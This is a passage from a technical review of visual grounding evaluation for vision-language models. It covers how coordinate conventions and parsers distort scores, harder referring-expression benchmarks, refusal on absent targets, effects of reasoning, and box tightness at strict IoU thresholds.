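| Gemma-4-E4B, plain text | 9.9 | 73.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, JSON | 5.9 | 76.1 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 75–85% |
| GPT-5.4, plain text | 42.1 | 34.0 | 35.6 | 28.9 | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 76.1 in JSON with y first and 5.9 with x first. An appendix table gives the y-first score as 81.1, the same as for the unspecified prompt, but the difference is far too large to be chance either way. The other models in the table, except GPT-5.4, also score far lower outside one format.

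Reading coordinates in the wrong convention doesn't always reduce the score to zero. An object that fills the photograph has nearly the same normalized coordinates whether x or y comes first, and so does any box that is symmetrical about the diagonal from the top left corner. A box given as two corners but read as one corner plus a width and height also stays close to the target if the object starts near the top left of the image. These boxes can leave a score of 10 or 20, which looks like the result of a weak model rather than a misread format.

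Geometry explains the zeros for centre-and-size boxes. Suppose the prompt asks for a centre and a size, but the model writes the usual corners of the example target, [400, 300, 600, 400]. The program takes (400, 300) as the centre, 600 as the width and 400 as the height. This box covers 240,000 pixels, including all 20,000 of the target, for an IoU of 0.08. Wherever the target is, the misread box and the target overlap along each axis on at most half of the length they cover together, so the IoU can never reach 0.5.

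*FindIt* confirmed this by rereading the same answers as corners. Qwen3-VL's F1 in JSON rose from 0.0 to 75.4, almost exactly its score when the prompt asked for corners. InternVL3's rose from 0.0 to 79.0. The paper summarizes the recovered scores as 50 to 75, but its full results range more widely, and Qwen2.5-VL in plain text recovers only 25.6. These models had mostly located the objects and written corners regardless of the instruction. Adding a definition of the four numbers to the prompt raised Qwen3.5's reasoning mode from 0 to 20.2 in plain text but left most of the open models at zero.

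GPT-5.4, by contrast, has a plain-text F1 between 32 and 42 across the four formats that use two corners or a corner with a size, so it appears to adapt its output to the prompt. With only 20 queries, the remaining differences could be noise. But its best score is far below what Qwen3-VL and Gemini reach in their usual formats. A developer who needs centre-and-size boxes will probably get better ones by asking a model for its usual corners and converting them, which takes two subtractions and two averages.

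### Why format adherence says little about correctness

When Qwen3-VL was prompted for centre-and-size boxes in JSON, 96% of its answers parsed, but none of its boxes passed. Format adherence measures whether an answer has the requested shape, and since most conventions use four numbers, an answer in the wrong convention usually has that shape too.

Other problems show up as low adherence. With its reasoning off, Qwen3.5 scored zero under every JSON key except "bbox_2d". Its adherence under those other keys was also zero, which made the fault easy to see. GLM-4.6V scored 84.3 on the RefCOCO average in plain text and 2.5 in JSON. It puts each box between special markers and repeats it several times, and *FindIt* reads only the first copy. In JSON mode the first copy is a bare list of numbers, which the JSON parser rejects. The low score therefore comes from how the model's syntax and the parser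 interact, and doesn't measure how well the model placed the boxes.

On one video task, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned nested lists where the parser expected labelled entries. A parser that accepted this layout raised format adherence from 6.2% to 94.5%, but F1 rose only from 1.9 to 14.0. Most of the newly readable boxes were wrong, so syntax explained only part of the original low score.

A prompt's wording may matter much less than the coordinate convention it asks for. *GroundingME*, a benchmark of difficult referring expressions, tested Qwen3-VL-8B with five wordings and measured 31.4% accuracy, with a spread of about 2 points. The model followed the requested format in 98.6% of its answers, so formatting errors don't explain most of its failures on the benchmark.

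### Models whose coordinates fit no single rule

*GroundingME* gives nearly all its models the same prompt, which asks for JSON containing corner coordinates with x first, or a null value if no object matches. It asks the Gemini 2.5 models for y first instead, because this measurably improved their accuracy. This agrees with *FindIt*'s result for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The benchmark's main results exclude GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Their boxes were badly displaced and distorted whether the researchers read the numbers as pixels or as normalized coordinates from 0 to 999, and no other format produced usable results. In the published example, the target is a plastic stool at [544, 1102, 940, 1498]. GPT-5 returned [320, 600, 520, 760], Claude [89, 632, 301, 869] and Grok [59, 322, 130, 410].

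GPT-5 may have roughly located the stool, but in a smaller copy of the photograph. Multiplying all four of its numbers by 1.85 gives a box with an IoU of 0.63. This is only suggestive, because it is one example and the factor was chosen after seeing the correct answer. No single factor brings Claude's or Grok's box near the stool.

Claude's convention also seems to change between tasks. In a separate run with tools for cropping and magnifying, it gave the location of a girl in a 7,680 by 5,046 pixel photograph as 0.4323, 0.6877, 0.4544 and 0.7134. If these numbers are fractions of the width and height, the box overlaps the girl with an IoU of 0.24, which is close but still a miss. A parser expecting pixels would instead produce a box smaller than one pixel in the top left corner. When *FindIt* gave Claude a picture of an object to find in another image, Claude changed the axis order from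 one query to the next, so no fixed parser could read all its answers.

Leaving these models out was reasonable, since a score near zero would have mixed coordinate errors with failures to find the object. But the benchmark's ranking therefore doesn't show how well these models understand the phrases. The RefCOCO scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude in *FindIt* avoid part of this problem, because RefCOCO's photographs are small enough that they aren't shrunk before reaching the models.

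### Three accounts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B

Published scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the RefCOCO datasets differ by far more than the usual gap between models. *FindIt* reports an average of 83.3. *Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a new way to write coordinates, reports 67.7 on RefCOCO. The model's developers report a higher score than either.

The first two numbers cover different data, since 83.3 averages six splits from all three datasets and 67.7 is for RefCOCO alone. Matching the datasets makes the gap wider:

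| Dataset | *FindIt*, F1 at IoU 0.5 | Zhu and colleagues, accuracy at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 86.1 | 67.7 |
| RefCOCO+ | 79.5 | 64.8 |
| RefCOCOg | 82.5 | 53.4 |

The first column averages the splits that *FindIt* tested in each dataset. The difference between F1 and accuracy can't explain the gap, because extra boxes would only lower F1. The sampling margin of about two points per split is also too small to explain it.

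Output format accounts for some of the variation. In *FindIt*, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 83.3 when the prompt specified no format, 79.9 when it asked for corners in plain text and 72.4 when it asked for corners in JSON. An evaluation that used only the JSON prompt could therefore score the model about 11 points lower than one that specified no format. *FindIt* doesn't test the developers' exact prompt for Qwen2.5-VL, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the one for its successor. That prompt asks for every object that matches the description, with coordinates in JSON, but doesn't specify their order or scale. The model can therefore use its usual order and scale, much as Qwen2.5-VL could with the prompt that worked best in *FindIt*.

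*LOCUS* states that the Qwen models' pretraining includes RefCOCO training data, which may raise their scores compared with other models'. This doesn't explain why evaluations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B disagree, because they all start from the same trained model and should benefit equally.

The coordinate scale is a plausible cause of the rest, though nobody has confirmed it. *FindIt* treats the model's output as pixels. Zhu and colleagues use a separate parser for each model and rescale every box to a range of 0 to 999, but they don't explain how they converted Qwen2.5-VL's pixel coordinates. Using the wrong image size in that conversion would shift and stretch every box. It would also affect the whole model family, and in their results even the 72-billion-parameter version scores only 70.4 on RefCOCO, compared with 91.6 for the much smaller GLM-4.1V-9B.

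Their results for the 3-billion-parameter version add to the doubt. Its accuracy on RefCOCO is 60.2% in one table, but in another only 20.4% of its boxes have an IoU below 0.5, which implies an accuracy of 79.6%. The second table covers 5,657 expressions, the size of testA, so the tables may use different splits. However, two models that the researchers trained score almost the same in both tables (79.0% and 79.4% for one, 93.1% and 92.9% for the other). The answers from the model they did not train were therefore probably produced or parsed differently for the two tables.

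In the second table, 54.6% of that model's boxes have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.7, and just 1.2% reach 0.95. A constant scale error of a few per cent would produce this pattern, with many boxes on the right object but with the wrong edges, and so would a tendency to draw loose boxes. But the 7B version's mean IoU on RefCOCO is 60.7 in Zhu and colleagues and about 77 in *FindIt*, so loose drawing alone can't explain its low score. None of this undermines the paper's main experiment, which compares coordinate designs after identical training.

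A scale mismatch is not always enough to explain why a model writes inaccurate boxes. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tests models on crowded scenes, with boxes written in coordinates from 0 to 1000. Qwen2.5-VL-7B does no better than chance, about 9%, at writing boxes, but it picks the right object from four marked boxes 53.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. Its training on pixel coordinates would explain the gap, but InternVL3-8B, whose coordinates *FindIt* treats as normalized, is also at chance when writing boxes. Choosing among four candidates is easier than searching a whole scene, so part of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of the search itself.

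### Checks for a reported score

*IoU-PD* (2026), which presents a training method for grounding, gives all models the same prompt, parser and scale, so differences in those settings can't favour one of them. But a shared prompt puts any model trained on another convention at a disadvantage, so *FindIt* searches for each model's best format. This search gives a better estimate of how well a model can locate things, though testing with a shared prompt is useful to a developer whose software accepts only one format.

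With either approach, several checks help to separate localization errors from reading errors:

- Publish the full prompt, the assumed order and scale, and the size of the image that the model processed. Nobody can verify pixel coordinates without that size.
- Report format adherence separately and explain what happens to unreadable answers. *WADE* (2026), a benchmark of floating waste, keeps them as failures with no correct boxes. *GroundingME* repairs them with a set of rules. Dropping them would inflate the score.
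- Read the saved answers again with the axes swapped, as corners instead of centres, and on another scale. This needs no new model runs, and a large jump in the score points to the wrong convention. The choice of reading should be fixed for each model on separate examples, because picking the best reading for each answer would turn some misses into lucky hits.
- Count boxes with reversed edges and boxes outside the image before correcting them. The parser in *IoU-PD* rearranges coordinates into valid corners and clips them to the allowed range. That is convenient for scoring, but it can hide the clearest signs of a wrong convention.
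- Include off-centre objects in wide and tall photographs, since large central objects can pass even when the axes are swapped.
- Run a model with a well-documented score through the same program first. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes out 18 points lower than in another evaluation of the same dataset, the parser and image size need checking before anyone ranks the models.

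## Finding the right object, and saying when it is absent

Even when a program reads a model's coordinates correctly, the box may be around the wrong object, such as a different zebra from the one described. RefCOCO is a weak test for this error because a model can often find the target without using the whole description.

### Why RefCOCO seldom tests identification

In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a RefCOCO phrase models need. In one test, they replaced every phrase with "the one", which doesn't describe the target. Qwen2.5-VL-72B still passed the IoU threshold of 0.5 on 35% of RefCOCO items. A guess often succeeds because many targets are large and prominent, and the model may have seen some of the photographs in training.

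They then deleted one descriptor from each phrase. RefCOCO phrases average fewer than four words, so this often leaves little more than a category name, which fits at least two objects in the photograph. Yet the model's accuracy only fell from 92.7% to 88.0%. When they shuffled the words of the original phrases instead, the model scored 82.8%.

Dong and colleagues also argue that RefCOCO photographs contain few distractors, meaning other objects of the target's category. Their statistics support this for RefCOCOg, which averages 1.64 distractors per image, but RefCOCO averages 3.99, almost the same as the 4.01 in their harder test. A minority of crowded photographs may raise RefCOCO's average. How closely the distractors resemble the target probably matters more than how many there are. For example, a model can locate the "giraffe on left" without using detailed information about either giraffe's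 appearance.

### How the harder tests are built

The Ref-Adv benchmark uses images with at least three objects of the target's category. GPT-4o picked the two that looked most alike to serve as the target and a "hard distractor", an object that fits only part of the description. GPT-4o then listed what separates this pair from the other candidates and what separates the two from each other. It combined a few of these details into a phrase, sometimes by negating a feature of the distractor ("not silver", for example). Three people checked each phrase, and the researchers discarded more than four fifths of the machine-written ones. People wrote a further subset. About 21% of the phrases contain an explicit negation, compared with 1% in RefCOCO.

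*GroundingME* uses much larger photographs and covers several kinds of difficulty. It has 204 queries that depend on fine visual differences, 300 that depend on spatial relations or counting, 300 with hidden or tiny targets, and 201 whose target is absent. The median target covers 1% of its image.

*RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has six tasks of 1,000 queries each. Three concern what is visible: an object's attributes, its position, and how it relates to others of its kind. The other three require following a chain of relations, recognizing an object that the query describes without naming, and rejecting a query that matches nothing.

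Ref-L4 changes the descriptions and the range of objects more than it changes how similar the distractors are to the target. About three quarters of its 18,653 objects come from Chen and colleagues' cleaned RefCOCO sets, and the rest come from Objects365, a detection dataset with more cluttered scenes. Adding Objects365 raised the number of categories from fewer than 80 to 365. GPT-4V wrote longer descriptions, and people reviewed them.

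| | Ref-Adv | GroundingME | RefBench-PRO | Ref-L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5,000 targets | 1,005 queries | 6,000 queries | 45,341 expressions |
| Length in words | 11.5 (mean) | 40 (median) | 12.4 (mean) | 24.2 (mean) |
| Queries with an absent target | None | 201 | 1,000 | None |
| Model that drafted the phrases | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4V |

### How far scores fall

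GPT-4o has the highest score on the full Ref-Adv set, 63.7%, but it picked from candidate objects that a separate segmenter had marked with numbers. Among the models that wrote coordinates themselves, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 59.4%.

Dong and colleagues tested newer models on Ref-Adv-s, a public subset of 1,142 items. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 68.0%, and Qwen3.5-27B, with about a fifteenth of the parameters, scored 67.3%. *FORUM* (Sato, Sanda and colleagues, 2026), a study of combining several models' answers, reports 65.1% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 64.7% for Gemma-4-31B on the same subset. The sampling margin is almost 3 points either way, so these scores don't establish a ranking.

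The next table compares each model's score on a harder test with its RefCOCO-family score from the same paper, which avoids most differences between evaluation programs.

| Harder test | Model | RefCOCO-family score | Score on the harder test | Source of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ref-Adv | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92.7 (RefCOCO) | 58.3 | Dong and colleagues |
| Ref-Adv-s | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 87.8 (RefCOCO+ validation) | 65.1 | Sato and colleagues |
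| GroundingME, targets present | Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.2 (RefCOCOg validation) | 38.8 | *GroundingME* |
| RefBench-PRO, targets present | Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.9 (average of all three) | 71.4 | Gao and colleagues |
| Ref-L4 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.3 (average of six splits) | 88.4 | *FindIt* |

All the scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5 except the 71.4 for RefBench-PRO, which averages accuracy over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. Some of that 18-point drop therefore comes from boxes that find the right object but fit it loosely.

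GroundingME shows the largest drop, but much of it has little to do with confusing similar objects. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 61.3% on fine visual differences and only 16.0% on tiny objects in very large photographs. The score on fine visual differences is the better measure of identification, and it is 27 points below the model's RefCOCOg score. The strongest model overall, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, scores 45.1% on the whole benchmark with reasoning off. That score includes the absent-target queries, all of which it gets wrong, and implies 56% accuracy when the target is present.

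Ref-Adv gives the clearest evidence of identification errors, because the main difference between its targets and RefCOCO's is that they appear alongside a very similar object. Dong and colleagues found that models often chose that object instead. More distractors make the task harder. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scores 70.1% with two or three distractors and 56.6% with seven or more, though only 129 items fall in the second group. Negation seems to matter less than the benchmark's design suggests. Sato and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored higher on phrases with a negation (57.5%) than on those without (48.7%), averaged over three IoU thresholds.

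Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash score at least as high on Ref-L4 as on RefCOCO, with GLM-4.6V-Flash scoring 86.7 on Ref-L4 and 84.3 on RefCOCO. Older models score lower on Ref-L4: InternVL3-8B drops from 78.1 to 68.8, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 83.3 to 77.3. *FindIt* lists COCO as the source of its Ref-L4 images, so its sample may leave out the harder Objects365 photographs. But Gao and colleagues also found almost no change for Ovis2.5-9B, which scored 90.3 on Ref-L4 and 90.1 on the RefCOCO family. For the best current models, Ref-L4 is about as close to saturation as RefCOCO.

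RefBench-PRO's scores for closed models need more caution. On the five tasks where the image contains the target, GPT-5 scores 26.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 9.6. Gemini's 10.4 on the attribute task is hard to reconcile with its 34.8% on fine visual differences in *GroundingME*, which asked Gemini to give the y coordinate first. The low score is more likely due to a misread coordinate order than to a failure to recognize colours and shapes.

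### When the target is absent

Every RefCOCO query has a target in the image, so drawing a box for every query doesn't lower a model's score. Outside the benchmark, people also ask about objects that aren't in the image, and a box around a similar object can be worse than no answer.

In *GroundingME*, a model refuses correctly by returning a null value instead of coordinates. The prompt also includes an instruction to make sure that every detail of the description is accurate. Gao and colleagues accept any answer that contains no box or states that the target is absent. Both benchmarks score refusals as right or wrong, without using the IoU threshold.

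In GroundingME, each description of an absent target fits an object in the photograph except for a false detail about its appearance, its parts, the text on it or its state. In one example, the query describes a child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the only similar child wears a short-sleeved white shirt and blue shorts. A model that matches only the general description will box that child.

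With reasoning off, 16 of the 25 models correctly refused none of the 201 queries, including all six Qwen3-VL models, which range from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. The paper attributes these failures to models automatically marking some object instead of reporting that nothing matched. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, correctly refusing 7.0% of the queries, followed by Llama-4-Maverick at 6.0%.

People do far better, although they took a different test. Annotators looked at 100 items, 51 of them with absent targets, and decided only whether to accept or reject each description. They were right 91% of the time. They didn't draw boxes, so this is not a human score for the whole benchmark. It also isn't directly comparable to a refusal rate, because a model that accepts everything has a refusal rate of 0% but would score 49% on the annotators' task.

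Refusal rates in RefBench-PRO are higher but still low. Qwen2-VL-7B refused correctly 28.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 23.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B 15.8%. Many other models, including GPT-5, have a dash instead of a refusal score, and the dash counts as zero in the overall average.

Gao and colleagues also asked five models a yes-or-no question about whether the target was present, without requesting a box. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly 55.1% of the time, although it had refused only 3.1% of the queries that asked for a box. Asking for a box therefore seems to make models less likely to refuse. But the models also did poorly on the yes-or-no question, where guessing would score about 50% and the best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored only 64.2%. Qwen2-VL-7B refused most often when asked for boxes but scored 51.7% on this question, so its refusals may reflect a general tendency to refuse more than careful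 checking.

D3, one of the datasets in *FindIt*, includes queries that match one object, several objects or none. The 1,000 sampled queries average 0.47 labelled boxes each, so more than half match nothing. F1 at IoU 0.5 ranges from 25.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 50.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-VL-8B, the leader on RefCOCO, scores 46.9.

These scores are no evidence that any of the models refuse well. A model could beat every score in the table without refusing once, by drawing one box for every query and drawing it perfectly wherever a target existed. If each matching query had a single target, 470 of the model's 1,000 boxes would be correct, giving a precision of 47%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 64 over the whole sample. D3 doesn't give a refusal rate, because the low scores also reflect missed objects and loose boxes.

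### Training a model to refuse

*GroundingME* tested whether models draw boxes for absent objects because their training includes too few examples where the target is missing. The researchers altered RefCOCOg phrases so that they no longer matched anything in the image, mixed them with unaltered phrases in five proportions, and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on each mixture.

The original model refused 30.5% of the altered RefCOCOg phrases held back for testing. After training with one altered phrase for every eight ordinary ones, it refused 83.5%, and its accuracy on ordinary RefCOCOg phrases rose from 88.2% to 90.4%.

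The skill transferred poorly to GroundingME. Training on the mixture with two altered phrases for each ordinary one raised correct refusals from 0% to 27.9%, but accuracy on targets that were present fell from 38.8% to about 25%. None of the five mixtures matched the original model's overall score of 31.0%. Some of the loss may come from fine-tuning on short, simple phrases, since even the mixture with the fewest altered phrases lowered accuracy on present targets to about 33%. The mixtures with more altered phrases probably also taught the model to refuse difficult queries that did have a target. A refusal rate means little without the accuracy on present targets, because a model that always answers null would score 100% on refusals.

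### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Many VLMs can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but this makes almost no difference on RefCOCO. In *FindIt*, reasoning raises Qwen3.5-9B's score from 86.5 to 86.8 on RefCOCO and from 82.4 to 83.6 on Ref-L4.

The gap is much larger on D3, where reasoning raises F1 from 36.2 to 47.0. Either more refusals or better handling of queries with several targets could explain this. The two runs also used different output formats, and about 4% of the answers with reasoning were unreadable. *FindIt* treats unreadable answers as containing no boxes, so they count as correct when a query matches nothing, even if they were failed attempts to give a box.

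Reasoning helps most on Ref-Adv-s, at least for models trained to do it. Qwen3-VL comes in an ordinary "Instruct" version and a "Thinking" version:

| Model | Instruct | Instruct, told to reason first | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.2 | 52.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 44.0 | 52.1 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.4 | 59.0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 57.3 | 59.3 | 67.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter Thinking model scores slightly higher than the ordinary 235-billion-parameter model. The Thinking and ordinary versions were trained differently, so the last column does not isolate the effect of the extra text. Instructions alone have a smaller and less reliable effect. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, they raised accuracy from 54.1% to 58.3% on the full benchmark but lowered it from 54.0% to 52.4% on the public subset.

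*GroundingME* finds that reasoning raises Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 47.3% to 70.0% on spatial relations and counting, but lowers it from 75.0% to 65.7% on fine visual differences. The other Qwen3-VL models also improve on the first and get worse on the second. Working in steps helps with a description like "to its right, there are five more flags". Spotting a small difference in texture depends on the model's initial reading of the image, and a long chain of text may lead the model to abandon a correct one.

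Reasoning also leads models to refuse some queries whose target is absent, but only 1.5% to 9.5% of them across the seven models tested. One reason is that a model can notice a mismatch and still box the object, as happened with the query about the child. In one attempt, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B noted that the sleeves and trousers did not match the description and correctly answered null. In another, it noted the same mismatches but supposed that the description might contain an error, and boxed the child anyway. When a text-only model picked the best-reasoned of 16 attempts at each query, without seeing the image, refusals rose from 5.7% to 15.4%. Across 16 attempts, the vision-language model therefore sometimes found a false detail that it would have missed in a single run.

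### Whether different models choose the same wrong object

Models from different companies tend to fail on the same items, so comparing their answers exposes fewer identification errors than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Sato and colleagues tested eight models on Ref-Adv-s and measured how strongly one model's errors predict another's, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.63 within a model family and 0.47 between families.

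That difference is enough to make agreement between models useful. In a group of Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, the chosen answer was right 31% of the time when only one model supported it, 60% with two and 85% with all three. Comparing models also revealed errors that repeated sampling missed. When Qwen3.5-27B gave much the same box in at least seven of eight samples but neither of the other models agreed, it was right only a third of the time, though there were just 39 such cases.

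The paper's claim that different models rarely fall for the same distractor is too strong, though. A correlation of 0.47 is substantial, and 15% of the answers that all three models supported were wrong. With another three models, choosing the box with the most support raised accuracy at IoU 0.5 to 69.8%, from 65.1% for the best of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On about 22% of the items, none of the three located the target, so no way of choosing among their boxes could have helped.

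### Whether these tests measure language more than localization

One objection to the harder tests is that their long or contrived phrases measure reading more than the ability to find objects. The results for Grounding DINO, a detector with much weaker language skills than a VLM, fit this objection well. Gao and colleagues report that it scores 86.6 on the RefCOCO family and 41.8 on Ref-L4. Most of Ref-L4's objects come from the RefCOCO sets, so unfamiliar objects can explain only part of the drop. The detector can find many of these objects from a short phrase but not from a description several sentences long.

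Phrase length is a poor explanation for why current VLMs pick the wrong object. Qwen3-VL-8B does as well on Ref-L4, whose phrases average 24 words, as on RefCOCO. It does much worse on Ref-Adv-s, whose phrases are less than half as long as Ref-L4's. Dong and colleagues argue that longer phrases can be easier, because each extra detail gives the model another way to find the target. For example, if a long phrase mentions a hat and only one person in the picture wears one, the model can find that person from the hat alone.

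Ref-Adv itself still has some of these shortcuts. Deleting one descriptor from its phrases lowers Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy from 58.3% to 51.9%. If every descriptor were necessary, each deletion would leave at least two objects that fit, and accuracy should fall much further.

The objection applies better to some tasks than to the tests as a whole. Counting flags or identifying an object from its purpose requires reasoning in words, so failing at it doesn't show that the model cannot see the object. On Ref-Adv, however, reading and looking are hard to separate, because the model has to check each detail of the phrase against two similar objects. Drawing the box isn't the main obstacle either, since GPT-4o failed on more than a third of the items even though it only had to choose a numbered candidate. The segmenter may not always have marked the target well, though.

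The researchers chose these phrases for their difficulty, so 68% accuracy on Ref-Adv-s doesn't mean that a model will misidentify a third of the objects people ask about in ordinary use. Models may also have an advantage on phrases that they or a related model drafted. GPT-4o wrote most of Ref-Adv and has the highest score on it, and a Qwen model both drafted and filtered the queries in RefBench-PRO, where Qwen3-VL-8B leads. But a model can still do badly on descriptions it drafted. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores only 18.7% on GroundingME, although people had rewritten many of its drafts.

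## How tightly boxes fit, and what rounding costs

Most boundary errors don't affect accuracy at IoU 0.5, so measuring them requires a stricter threshold. At 0.95, a predicted box for a square target 200 pixels wide fails if each edge lies more than about 2.5 pixels inside the matching edge of the labelled box.

### How far scores fall

Zhu and colleagues and *GroundAnything* both scored RefCOCO boxes at IoU 0.5 and 0.95. The "share kept" column divides the score at 0.95 by the score at 0.5, which gives the fraction of boxes in roughly the right place that also fit tightly.

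| Model | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.95 | Share kept | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 91.6 | 28.9 | 32% | Zhu and colleagues |
| GLM-4.6V (106B) | 88.5 | 32.9 | 37% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Rex-Omni | 88.2 | 31.1 | 35% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 57.5 | 25.7 | 45% | Zhu and colleagues |
| GroundAnything-VLM | 95.5 | 48.0 | 50% | *GroundAnything* |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 95.1 | 45.6 | 48% | *GroundAnything* |
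| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 37.1 | 40% | *GroundAnything* |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.5 | 39.8 | 43% | *GroundAnything* |
| LocateAnything-3B | 92.7 | 44.3 | 48% | *GroundAnything* |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 90.4 | 14.2 | 16% | *GroundAnything* |

For every model in the table, about half or more of the boxes that pass at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fail at 0.95. The table includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so at least one closed model from autumn 2026 has public RefCOCO scores.

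The stricter threshold also changes the ranking. GLM-4.1V-9B leads the much larger GLM-4.6V by 3 points at 0.5 and trails it by 4 at 0.95. MiMo-VL-7B-RL is 3 points behind GPT-6 Astra at 0.5 and 23 points behind at 0.95, so it finds nearly as many targets but draws much looser boxes around them.

Many of the boxes that miss the 0.95 threshold come close to it. Hi-R1, the 3-billion-parameter grounding model that Zhu and colleagues trained, reaches 0.95 with 33.7% of its RefCOCO boxes. Another 25.6% fall between 0.9 and 0.95, 27.7% between 0.7 and 0.9, and only 7.1% below 0.5.

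The fit depends heavily on the size of the target. This table gives Hi-R1's accuracy on five test splits of the RefCOCO family combined:

| Target's share of the image | Expressions | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 375 | 67.5 | 51.2 | 39.5 | 14.7 | 1.3 |
| 5–10% | 7,953 | 83.6 | 73.1 | 62.9 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| Over 10% | 22,641 | 88.9 | 83.0 | 76.6 | 61.6 | 39.0 |

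Only about five of the 375 smallest targets got a box that passes at 0.95. Part of the reason is geometric. *GroundAnything* works out the case of a box that has the right size but sits δ pixels too far to one side of a target *w* pixels wide:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w-\delta}{w+\delta}$$

IoU stays at 0.95 or above only if δ is at most *w*/39, which is about 5 pixels for a target 200 pixels wide and 1.3 pixels for one 50 pixels wide. A model whose box edges are typically 2 pixels off therefore usually meets the 0.95 threshold on large targets but not on small ones.

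### Why strict scores vary between evaluations

Strict scores are more sensitive to coordinate conventions than scores at 0.5. If a program reads the example target from (400, 300) to (600, 400) on a scale that is 1% too large, a perfect answer's IoU drops to 0.89, which passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.95. Confusing a 0–999 scale with a 0–1000 scale has much less effect, lowering the IoU for the same box to only 0.99.

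Two papers report very different scores for DeepSeek-VL2-Small on the RefCOCOg validation set. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LocateAnything*, report 92.4 at IoU 0.5 and 45.6 at 0.95, while *GroundAnything* reports 59.9 and 0.9. A model that drew boxes as loose as the second pair of scores implies could not have produced the first pair, so the second evaluation probably had a prompt or scale mismatch. Comparisons at 0.95 are safest within a single evaluation.

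### Dedicated detectors lose most of their score too

An object detector predicts the edges of a box as real numbers, so it has no digits or steps to round to. If rounding were the main reason why VLMs fail at 0.95, detectors should do much better there. Wang and colleagues compare their 3-billion-parameter model with detectors on several datasets, using F1:

| Dataset | Detector | Detector at 0.5 | Detector at 0.95 | LocateAnything-3B at 0.5 | LocateAnything-3B at 0.95 |
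|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday objects) | DINO-Swin-L | 75.6 | 25.4 | 70.1 | 19.3 |
| LVIS (many rare categories) | Grounding DINO | 47.7 | 22.7 | 62.3 | 31.1 |
| Dense200 (crowded scenes) | Grounding DINO | 36.9 | 19.7 | 74.0 | 18.5 |
| VisDrone (tiny objects seen from drones) | Grounding DINO | 55.2 | 3.9 | 63.0 | 3.2 |
| DocLayNet (regions of document pages) | DocLayout-YOLO | 91.2 | 52.1 | 91.1 | 35.8 |

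DINO-Swin-L was trained on COCO's own training labels, but its score still falls to a third at an IoU threshold of 0.95. At that threshold it leads LocateAnything-3B by 6 points, and other detectors do worse. DETR-R50, an older design, drops from 65.9 at 0.5 to 13.6 at 0.95.

On Dense200, Grounding DINO finds far fewer objects than LocateAnything-3B but fits boxes more tightly to the ones it finds, keeping about half of its score when the required overlap (IoU) rises from 0.5 to 0.95. On VisDrone, both systems score poorly at 0.95. GPT-6 Astra does no better, and *GroundAnything* reports that its VisDrone score falls from 65.2 at 0.5 to 2.7 at 0.95.

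The DocLayNet results are the clearest sign of a weakness in the VLM itself. LocateAnything-3B and the detector DocLayout-YOLO find the same share of page regions, but DocLayout-YOLO scores 16 points higher at an IoU threshold of 0.95. Tight boxes are therefore possible on these pages, and LocateAnything-3B often doesn't draw them. DocLayout-YOLO specializes in document layout, so part of its lead may come from learning where this dataset's annotators place box edges.

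### The cost of rounding

Suppose a model writes each coordinate on a scale of *N* steps across an image that is *S* pixels wide. One step covers *S*/*N* pixels. If the model knows exactly where an edge is and writes the nearest step, the largest possible error is half a step:

$$e = \frac{S}{2N}$$

The worst case for a target of width *w* and height *h* is that all four edges move inward by *e*. The predicted box then lies entirely inside the target, so the intersection is the predicted box and the union is the target:

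$$\text{IoU} = \frac{(w-2e)(h-2e)}{wh}$$

Moving the edges outward or sideways by the same amount lowers IoU slightly less than moving them inward. If the image isn't square, *e* differs between the horizontal and vertical directions.

A square object 50 pixels wide in a 640-by-640-pixel image shows the effect of rounding. With 1,000 steps across the image, each step covers 0.64 pixels, so rounding moves each edge of the box by at most 0.32 pixels. The lowest possible IoU is 49.36²/50², or just over 0.97. With 100 steps, the largest error is 3.2 pixels and the IoU can fall to 43.6²/50², or 0.76. In an image of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, 1,000 steps allow errors of 4 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically, so the IoU for an object of the same pixel size can fall to (42 × 44)/2,500, or 0.74.

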